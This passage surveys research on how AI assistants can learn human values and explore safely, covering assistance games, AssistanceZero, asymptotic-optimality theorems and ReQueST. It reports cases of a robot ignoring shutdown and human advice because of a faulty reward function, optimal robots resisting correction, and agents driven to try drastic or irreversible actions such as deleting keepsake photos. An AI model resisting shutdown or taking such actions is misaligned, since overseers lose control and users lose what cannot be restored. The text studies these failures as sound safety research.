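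Γ = Δ² / I.

A costly action can have a low ratio of cost to information if it provides a lot of information, but an action that provides little has a low ratio only if it costs almost nothing.

The ratio leads to a bound on regret in four steps. Leaving aside the averaging over possible histories, these are:

1. Rearranging the definition gives the regret in round t as Δₜ = √(Γₜ × Iₜ).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these terms over T rounds is at most √(ΣΓₜ) × √(ΣIₜ).
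3. The information gains add up to everything the agent has learned about φ and θ, which is at most A ln(4T), where A is the number of actions and queries together.
4. Jeon and Van Roy prove that under their rule the ratios add up to at most 33√(A × T³).

Combining these gives

expected regret after T rounds ≤ √(33 ln(4T)) × A^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

This bound is sublinear. Ignoring the logarithm, 16 times as many rounds bring only 8 times as much regret. But the bound is very loose in practice. No agent can lose more than 2 per round here, and with 16 actions and 16 queries the formula stays above 2 per round until about a billion rounds have passed.

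Jeon and Van Roy also simulated ten random problems with 16 environment actions each, comparing information-directed sampling with two agents that explored first. One agent tried every action and query 100 times, which took 3,200 rounds, and the other tried each 500 times, which took 16,000. They still sometimes failed to identify the best action, and their regret kept growing linearly. The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, which is better than the theorem guarantees and matches its performance in ordinary bandits. The comparison is limited because it included no other method that asks selectively, and because the simulated human's replies followed exactly the pattern the agent assumed.

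The photo example illustrates the ratio. Learning the owner's wishes provides 0.47 bits of information when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and three of the four choices reveal those wishes completely.

| Choice | Expected regret | Information gained (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20 | 0.47 | 853 |
| Hide reversibly | 2.9 | 0.47 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 9 | 0 | infinite |
| Ask, then act | 1 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

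Under information-directed sampling, the agent asks about the first batch and then acts on the answer. The value-of-information calculation gives the same result here, but the two methods can differ because the ratio that information-directed sampling minimizes doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. If the keepsake probability were 95% and only one batch were left, the loss from asking would exceed the value of the answer, but the agent would still ask.

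The ratio also counts all information about φ and θ, whether or not it could affect a decision. If two questions cost the same, the agent prefers the one with the more informative answer, even if that answer wouldn't affect what it should do. This hardly matters in Jeon and Van Roy's problem, where every unknown affects some reward, but it would for an assistant that could ask its owner about anything.

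Nothing fatal can happen in Jeon and Van Roy's model, although they introduce their problem with a warning about "fatal edge cases" that a first phase of exploration might miss. Environment actions earn between 0 and 1, no action affects later rounds, and the worst thing the agent can do is make a query, which costs 1. The model therefore leaves out irreversible harm. In the photo example, by contrast, a wrong deletion is 200 times as bad as a question. The ratio would not prevent such harm either, because it depends on expected regret. At a keepsake probability of 0.4%, the agent would delete without asking under both information-directed sampling and the value of information, and about four in a thousand owners would lose their photographs.

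### Assistance games

Unlike information-directed sampling, an assistance game doesn't need a formula for trading regret against information, because the robot maximises the total reward it shares with the human. The robot plans ahead, accounting for how its posterior will change with what it observes. A question that leads to better decisions later raises the value of the plan, and the robot asks it if the improvement exceeds the cost. It uses the same calculation to decide when to act and when to wait.

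Suppose the photo owner is about to sort a folder by hand, which will reveal as much as an answer would, and the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2. Waiting is then worth 9 − 0.2 = 8.8, compared with 8 for asking and 6.1 for hiding, so the assistant should wait. If the owner had no plans to sort the folder, the assistant would learn nothing by waiting and should ask.

The human can also account for the robot's ignorance. In inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, a robot watches someone pursue their own goals and infers the reward function that explains their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this can be suboptimal for the pair, because the best joint solution may require the human to teach. An owner who knows the assistant is watching might start with a folder that makes their preferences obvious, even if another folder is more urgent.

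This kind of planning takes an enormous amount of computation. The standard approach converts the game into a problem for a single planner, which must choose a rule that assigns a human action to each hypothesis about the human's values. With ten possible actions and 20 hypotheses, there are 10^20 such rules. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), this exponential growth made all but trivial games impractical to solve. The paper's more efficient method made larger games solvable.

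### AssistanceZero

The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues is the largest test so far of whether a system can plan under this much uncertainty. The human and the assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the blueprint. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions, but it cannot ask a question in words, so it has to learn by watching the human build and by trying things that the human may correct.

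Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly towards higher reward. It failed almost completely because most of the assistant's early placements were wrong, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks then helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this change could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting.

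Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, with a neural network that has four outputs:

- which actions look promising
- how much total reward to expect from the current position
- what the human will probably do next
- how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house

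The last output serves as the posterior. To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations, using the predicted human moves and averaging the reward over the predicted houses. It starts on a foundation that nearly every plausible house needs, but leaves the decorations until it has seen more.

Training required a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and tested eight models of their behaviour. Models that assumed people build almost optimally were bad at predicting real players and produced the worst assistants. The best approach combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

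In tests on houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced this simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate human players and then a human expert helper built only 3% and saved about four actions.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how it handled corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

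These results are good evidence that an assistant can plan sensibly when there are more than 10^400 possible goals. But they come from a setting where mistakes do little harm. A misplaced block carries a penalty of 1 and anyone can remove it, so trying something and waiting for a correction is often as good as asking. That strategy would be disastrous for an assistant that could delete things permanently.

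Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, the hidden goal would be a description of a task, and a second language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Current training usually rewards single responses, which discourages a model from asking what the user means. Rewarding the whole conversation should make clarifying questions worthwhile.

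### Learning to understand each other

AssistanceZero's training is not guaranteed to find the best strategy. Two papers from July 2026 provide guarantees for simpler games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a human and an assistant who start without a common language and have to develop one as they work. In their method, the human keeps the same way of signalling for long stretches, while the assistant runs a separate learning process for each human action it might see, so it can adapt when the signals change. If the two agree on a code beforehand, regret over time T grows roughly as T^(1/2) instead of T^(3/4), measured against the same 63% benchmark.

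These guarantees require the assistant to observe the reward after every round, which Jeon and Van Roy's agent never does. They also require that the human's preferences, which may change from round to round, don't change in response to what the pair have done. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the history, regret would grow linearly with the number of rounds in some games. For example, with three possible preferences and only two signals, the adversary could always choose a preference that the current signals convey badly, and the pair would lose at least one unit of reward every six rounds on average. The guarantees may not carry over to real people, who are not adversaries but whose preferences do respond to what an assistant does for them.

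In some games, the human can answer the robot's question by choosing between equally good moves, so answering doesn't set back the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that in such games the robot can learn the goal from a single action. Their example starts with two stacked blocks and two more to place, one by the human and then one by the robot. Under goal A, both go on the side, while under goal B, one goes on the side and the other on top.

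Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.25 and the human places a block on the side, which is the only good move under A and one of two good moves under B. A robot that takes the move at face value assumes the human would make it with probability 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of A only to 0.4, and the robot completes B. Placing a block on top instead is wrong for A and also leads the robot to complete B, so a human who wants A cannot get it with either move.

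Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would place a block on top to avoid ambiguity, so a block on the side must mean A. The robot becomes certain of A without the human giving up anything to inform it. The computation is also quick, taking time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

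This works only if the human signals deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that reads actions this way gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. This is true of someone who wants A, but a person who wants B and doesn't know the convention will place the first block on the side about half the time, and the robot will then confidently build A. With the probabilities above, it would build the wrong shape for 37.5% of such uninformed people, compared with 25% for the robot that takes moves at face value. People might learn the convention after a few mistakes, and those mistakes are acceptable with toy blocks.

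### When the true values are missing

Every method in this section calculates the worth of an answer from the system's own posterior. If the person's real values are not among its hypotheses, the system may calculate that a question isn't worth asking when it most needs to ask. Suppose the owner treasures duplicate photos only if they show a parent who has died. An assistant without that hypothesis will become more confident that all duplicates are clutter each time the owner throws away holiday snaps. Once the probability it assigns to duplicates being keepsakes falls below 0.5%, it will delete the parent's pictures without asking.

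*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of this failure. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and advises the robot. In nine cases out of ten, the robot's reward function is correct, so the advice is useful and the robot follows it. In the tenth, a programmer's sign error makes it value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it calculates that the advice has no value and takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The disaster occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. This outweighs the reward from the other 95%, where the robot gets at most 2.

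Carey then adds a shutdown instruction, which the faulty robot ignores for the same reason. Forcing the robot to obey works better, because the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, for an expected reward of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the instruction is available. A large reward for shutting down makes even a properly working robot shut down, so it never does anything useful. A shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned helps only if avoiding shutdown reduces its reward. If avoiding shutdown increases its reward even slightly, the robot does so. Theoretical guarantees that a robot will defer to a human assume that its posterior is correct, and the faulty robot's is not.

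The LessWrong post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that every method can fail if its developers implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Carey's answer is that a shutdown button exists for cases in which everything else has failed, so it adds little protection if it works only when the rest of the system is free of errors. This seems right to the extent that people rely on the robot's uncertainty as their main safeguard. The post also identifies problems that arise without any programming error. An optimal robot can resist correction if the game repeats, if the human is not fully rational or if feedback has a cost. The post nevertheless suggests that a class of "near-corrigible behavior" may protect against the most catastrophic outcomes.

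Another reply is that a system can notice when none of its hypotheses fits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac observe that a robot would typically lose confidence and not act if it saw actions that were very unlikely under every goal. Carey describes a similar check by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot follows the human's suggestions for a set number of steps and then tests whether its model would have predicted them. Such checks work only if the misfit shows up in time. If the owner has sorted only holiday snaps so far, the clutter hypothesis fits perfectly until the assistant reaches the folder with the parent's pictures. Carey also points out that a check for some kinds of error leaves the system exposed to the others.

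Developers can also give the system more hypotheses. AssistanceZero predicts each block separately, so it can represent houses that weren't in its training examples, and it helped people build some of these. But those houses came from the same collection as the training examples, and nobody tested it on a person who wanted to build something else entirely.

The photo assistant could instead reserve some probability for values it has not thought of. Suppose it always allows a 1% chance that deleting a batch will lose the owner 200 for a reason outside its hypotheses. Since 1% is above the 0.5% limit, it will never delete a batch without asking about it first. If it asks about all 50 batches, the questions take 50 of the 450 the owner could gain, and this regret grows linearly with the number of batches because the reserve never shrinks. The assistant fails by Jeon and Van Roy's standard, but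 many owners would gladly give up a ninth of the benefit to keep their photographs safe.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. If Berlin is right, a person may have no true utility function for an assistant to discover, and an assistant that is uncertain only about which function is correct does not account for this. The 0.5% limit would then be meaningless in some cases, because it divides the harm of an interruption by the harm of losing a photograph. The objection is weaker for everyday tasks, in which people make such trade-offs all the time. An owner who cannot make the trade-off can still tell the assistant never to delete a photograph without asking, because that instruction requires no common scale.

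## Why thorough exploration fails when some harm cannot be undone

Posterior sampling and optimism keep regret low only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Researchers usually build this condition into their model of the world, where it is easy to overlook. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action set the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Much of the theory also assumes ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 if it acts suitably. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ergodic world contains no real danger.

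The assumption also takes other forms. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the standard model of online learning, the agent's actions have no permanent effect. In reinforcement learning, the environment often resets at the start of each episode, so damage done in one episode doesn't carry over to the next.

Many simplifying assumptions do little harm when they are slightly wrong. For example, an algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only a little worse when the noise has another shape. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. An algorithm that relies on ergodicity can fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because the assumption rules out such failures.

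The photo archive met the condition only in a narrow sense. Deleting a batch of keepsakes loses 200, but the next batch arrives as usual and the assistant can still earn the full reward from it. Suppose one wrong action corrupts the whole archive, so that no later batch is worth anything. The regret from lost future batches then grows by 9 per round, reaching 450 after 50 rounds and 9,000 after 1,000, so its average per round never falls.

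Some researchers keep their guarantees in worlds where some harm cannot be undone by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current position rather than from the start. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent that has ruined everything then counts as a success, because its remaining actions are all equally bad and any choice matches the best policy still available.

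### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with what they call the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an agent makes a single decision. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know in advance which is which. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had used a similar world in a proof, with a reward of 1 per round in heaven and 0 in hell.

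With those rewards, no strategy keeps expected regret low in both worlds. Suppose the agent takes the left-hand action with probability p. Its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T if heaven is on the left and pT if heaven is on the right. These add up to T, so in at least one world its expected regret is at least T/2. Learning can't help, because the agent gets no evidence until after it has made a choice it can't undo.

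The problem remains even when the agent has a safe default. Suppose the agent can stay where it is for 0.5 per round or open a door that leads to either heaven or hell. If it waits τ of T rounds before opening the door, it loses 0.5τ if heaven is behind it and 0.5(T − τ) if hell is. These losses add up to T/2, so the larger is at least T/4, even if the agent never opens the door. Regret counts the two losses equally, but many people would not, because staying put forgoes an improvement while opening the door may destroy something the agent's owner already had.

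The uncertainty can also be about values. An assistant that looks after a dead owner's letters might have to publish or burn them without knowing which the owner wanted, and nobody is left to react to either choice. In practice it would have clues, such as what the owner did with earlier letters. The Heaven or Hell problem rules out a guarantee only when the agent has no other information. Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem by what they assume: that errors are recoverable, that the agent knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or that it can ask a mentor.

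### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues study a goal that sounds more modest than low regret. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1.

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V*(h) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from that point on, and V^π(h) is the expected reward of the agent's policy π. Both values discount later rewards and lie between 0 and 1. A computable environment is any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including those with traps and those whose rules change. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between the two values approach zero over time.

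Since V*(h) starts from wherever the agent has ended up, the agent never has to make up for past losses. Cohen and colleagues prove that even this undemanding goal dooms the agent. Their No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. An agent has access to an event if recognisable opportunities keep arising in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain minimum probability. For weakly optimal agents, those opportunities must also take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

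If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated", meaning that it has lost access to destruction. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

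The proof rests on a "try everything" lemma. Take any plan that a program could carry out and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out that plan in that situation infinitely many times. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose the agent tries the plan ten times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh try, which brings maximal reward forever. This world is computable too, so the agent must also become optimal there.
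3. Because the agent never makes the eleventh try, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. Each time the situation comes up in the second world, trying the plan would be worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the agent does instead stays below 1 by some margin.
5. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

If each try causes destruction with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, and the theorem follows from this bound. For ε = 1%, the bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

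Exploring less and less often doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. Over 1,000 rounds, the average chance per round is only about 0.65%, and it keeps falling as rounds are added, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 without a catastrophe is 1 in 1,001. This is why Plaut and colleagues (2024) want the total probability of catastrophe, not just the average, to tend to zero.

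One of the three researchers who proved the theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The No Heaven assumption rules out the one case in which an agent could safely stop exploring. If the agent already receives near-maximal reward and will do so forever, no untried plan can offer much more. People could arrange this for an agent able to recognise the arrangement, but Cohen and colleagues note that this would more or less freeze its policy.

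### Why posterior sampling is no exception

Cohen and colleagues list posterior sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is, and proved a slightly different property, that the expected gap tends to zero. The theorem's conclusion doesn't seem to depend on this difference, because Cohen and colleagues also state that posterior sampling tries everything whether or not the true environment contains a heaven.

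This is plausible because of how the agent chooses actions. The hypothesis that the eleventh try leads to heaven makes the same predictions as the truth until the agent makes that try, so no earlier evidence can count against it. Its probability therefore never falls to zero, and the agent eventually draws it. When the eleventh try fails, the agent can still draw a similar hypothesis about the twelfth.

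With only two hypotheses, the photo assistant never hid a photo, because hiding was not the best action under either. If it considered every computable hypothesis, every action, including emailing the whole archive to strangers, would be best under some of them. A wider set of hypotheses is less likely to leave out the truth, but under posterior sampling it also adds hypotheses that could lead the assistant to do something drastic.

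Methods that explore to gain information have the same problem. BayesExp, for example, explores whenever it expects to learn enough. Leike and Hutter note that it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells gave rewards, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 per step forever. They tested posterior sampling, BayesExp and a third asymptotically optimal agent called Inq, and averaged the results over 20 runs. These agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, avoided the traps. The agents planned approximately and only six steps ahead, so short-sighted planning may explain some of the failures.

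### From the agent's destruction to the user's loss

The proof applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction. An event can be any set of histories, where a history records every action, observation and reward, so "the assistant permanently deletes the only pictures of the owner's mother" is one possible event. If the assistant is asymptotically optimal and the No Heaven assumption holds, it will either delete the pictures or lose the ability to delete them. An environment in this theory also includes whatever produces the reward. A wild hypothesis about the owner's values, such as that an eleventh deletion would make her happy forever, therefore has the same role in the proof as a wild hypothesis about physics.

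An agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost useful abilities, but an assistant may lose the ability to destroy a user's photographs simply because the user made a backup or withdrew its permission to delete. Parents protect a toddler in a similar way when they make a home safe. Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as surroundings that are nearly ergodic in the respects that matter: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Providing this protection gets harder as an assistant's powers grow, because somebody has to think of each serious harm and block it, and the assistant will try whatever remains possible.

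The harm also has to appear in the history. If the owner grieves over a lost picture but the assistant receives no sign of her grief, that grief is not an event in this sense, although the command that deleted the picture is. The agents in the theorem also observe their reward at every step, which an assistant often cannot do.

The theorem gives no timescale. "With probability 1" refers to an unlimited future, and an agent that tries everything infinitely often might not try anything dangerous for a million years. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how likely harm is in the first decade.

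Designers don't have to build an agent that succeeds in every computable world. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's forum post about the theorem, argued that people can do well without such exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. Both points seem right. An agent with a narrower set of hypotheses doesn't have to try everything, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it faces the same choice on a smaller scale whenever an action might be ruinous but would bring a large benefit under a hypothesis it takes seriously. Cohen advises in the post that agents shouldn't explore at all, and that a person or some other trusted entity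 should do it for them.

### Agents that stop exploring

Alternatively, an agent can explore only when it expects the knowledge to be worth the risk. A Bayes-optimal agent does this by planning ahead over its posterior, as the robot in an assistance game does. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior over all computable environments. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether.

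In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent chooses at each step between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, so the probability that action 1 gives a reward from step 0 is 1/4. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

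Suppose the agent tries action 1 once at the start, keeps using it if it pays, and otherwise takes action 0 from then on. The value of this plan is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Never exploring is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Another try is then worth at most

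(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never explores again. If action 1 actually starts paying at step 150, the agent forgoes half of the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

A failed try in this example loses only one step's reward. If it led to a reward of 0 forever, the first try would be worth just 0.25 and the agent would never explore. Posterior sampling lacks this kind of caution.

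But how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior, and a bad prior can make it far too cautious. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which assigns a high probability to the agent going to hell if it ever departs from a certain policy. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never learns what would happen if it did. In one version, the hell hypothesis keeps a probability of 10/11, so departing from the policy is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the alternative is perfect. The agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits and whose policy gets only every third bit right. With the wrong prior, it would keep following that policy indefinitely, though random guessing would get half the bits right.

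The usual remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still names posterior sampling as a way to do this, which brings back the danger in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Cohen writes in his forum post that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nobody can say it will find the right balance, since almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

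*Musings on Exploration*, a post on the same subject, argues more optimistically that an agent that understands something of how the world works can usually check whether a feared trap is real without walking into it. For example, small tests in uninhabited areas show what a full nuclear arsenal would do. A commenter replied that this is not always possible, because some false hypotheses predict everything correctly up to a critical moment, and no earlier evidence can rule them out.

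The same commenter observed that whether a world contains a trap depends partly on how the agent describes its uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.5, and each otherwise leads to hell. If the outcomes are truly random, A is the best action and choosing it causes no regret. If hidden facts instead settle each outcome in advance, independently of the other, someone who knew those facts would reach heaven with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Compared with that person, an agent that chooses A has an expected regret of 0.15 per round forever. In both cases the agent chooses A, and the people affected have a 30% chance of hell. The commenter concluded that designers cannot realistically hope for an agent that is almost certain to handle every trap, but can aim for one that acts optimally given the designers' own beliefs.

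### Safe in the end, or safe until a given date

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a 2019 post, Cohen asked what kind of guarantee is possible for a system that learns human values. He imagined an agent that correctly interprets evidence about what people want. Some sequence of observations would presumably still convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a minute probability of flipping exactly the bits needed to produce such a sequence. Nobody can therefore say that the agent will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

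In the long run, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent agent should be able to allow for. Cohen concluded that the agent is presumably still asymptotically safe. He called cosmic rays a risk he was willing to take, but wanted to know whether designers could aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

One commenter replied that Cohen had shown only that nobody yet had a stronger result. The commenter thought it should be possible to prove a "probably approximately correct" bound for an agent that interprets evidence correctly. Under such a bound, the agent would be within ε of optimal by time T, except with a small probability δ that shrinks as T grows. The commenter had not looked up the relevant results, but expected them to hold for MDPs and probably not for general environments.

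Allowing a small probability of failure is sensible, since almost everybody would accept an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, even though it fails the probability-1 standard. But a bound on how well the agent performs by time T permits any amount of harm before T. If performance is measured from the agent's current position, an agent already in a trap meets the bound perfectly. Users need a bound on the chance of serious harm at any point up to T, such as one in a million over ten years. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the related idea of estimating a context-specific bound on the probability of violating a safety specification. A bound computed from a posterior still depends on the prior having given the truth some probability.

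The commenters also disagreed about how often mistakes are truly irreversible. One proposed assuming that the agent has a baseline policy that, barring catastrophes, always leaves it able to return to the best course. Another replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. The answer was that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption is roughly true. Anthropic's finding that about 0.8% of its agents' actions appeared irreversible fits this view. But those agents were mostly choosing sensible actions to complete a task, while an agent that tries everything would also take actions that are not sensible.

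### Optimism only where mistakes are cheap

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that an agent should be optimistic where resolving uncertainty would do little harm and pessimistic where it would do a lot. This is a middle ground between trying everything and never exploring. In a bandit problem, an optimistic agent can correct its estimate after a disappointing reward, but in a trap the correction comes too late to undo the harm.

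The photo assistant could then hide a batch freely, but when deciding whether to delete, it would assume every batch was keepsakes until the owner's reaction showed otherwise. This is the earlier rule of hiding the first batch and then following the reaction.

Kosoy also sketches a procedure for more complicated cases. The agent starts by exploring freely among actions that are safe under all of its hypotheses. If what it learns rules out some hypotheses, it adds any actions that are safe under all those that remain, then repeats the process. It may find the best policy, or it may get stuck because no safe action can distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

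Kosoy offers the principle as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy that may be good enough, because computing that policy exactly is NP-hard and so probably has no efficient method. She would also extend this caution to mistakes that are reversible but very damaging. Many regret bounds grow with the damage from the worst possible mistake, so an agent that avoids such mistakes might learn faster as well as more safely.

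The agent still has to know which mistakes can be undone. Suppose the photo software permanently empties its hidden folder after 30 days and the assistant doesn't know this. The assistant would then be optimistic about hiding the photographs, even though that would destroy them as surely as deleting them.

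## Learning values from questions alone, before acting

An assistant could leave the real archive alone at first instead of exploring it cautiously. It would show the owner a mock-up of the archive with a batch of duplicates gone, ask what they thought, and act only after enough answers. Answering would take some of the owner's time, but it would put no photographs at risk. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) let a system ask about any situation, including ones it has never been in, and note that such a system faces no trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

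### How ReQueST works

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", applies this idea to agents that learn from video-like input. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed it for an agent that starts out knowing neither what its actions do nor which outcomes are good or unsafe. The user can recognise a good or unsafe outcome on seeing it, but their time is expensive. The method has six steps:

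1. The agent records behaviour in a training environment, without feedback from the user, and trains a model of the world that predicts what each action leads to.
2. It uses this model to invent trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions that never happened.
3. The user labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. Their average prediction, with a fixed reward for each label, serves as the reward model.
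5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. In the real environment, the agent simulates many courses of action, starts on the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

Ideally, the agent would show the user the trajectory with the highest value of information, but this is too hard to compute. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler criteria and generate a separate trajectory for each. The examples in the table come from a car-racing game.

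| The trajectory has the... | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| most disagreement among the four networks | Find labels that would change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| highest predicted reward | Expose bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
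| greatest distance from earlier queries | Cover situations unlike those already labelled | The car stays still |

For each criterion, the agent searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) is the trajectory's score on the criterion, p(τ) is its probability according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is zero, the search may produce scenes that could never happen or that the user can't interpret. If λ is very high, it produces only ordinary scenes.

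A photo assistant could use the same criteria. To apply the second, it would show the owner the archive it considers ideal. If pictures of a dead parent were missing from that archive, the owner could object before the assistant deleted anything.

### The navigation and car-racing results

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square map to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it always starts in the corner near the goal, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner, near the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with agents that could ask only about places they had visited. Those agents never went near the trap in training, so they recognised none of the unsafe states and failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states and never entered one.

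It also exposed an error in its reward model. The early examples of good states lay above and to the right of the starting point, so the reward model predicted that going past the goal in that direction would also be good. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner. The error disappeared once the user had labelled these as neutral.

The task was easy for ReQueST in several ways. The researchers wrote the world model by hand instead of having the agent learn it, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map, so the agent could ask about the trap directly. The user was a program that knew the true rewards. The researchers also designed the test so that an agent asking only about places it had visited would miss the trap. When training and test conditions matched, ReQueST did about as well as the other agents or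 worse. The experiment still shows that asking about unvisited places can prevent harm if the agent has an accurate map.

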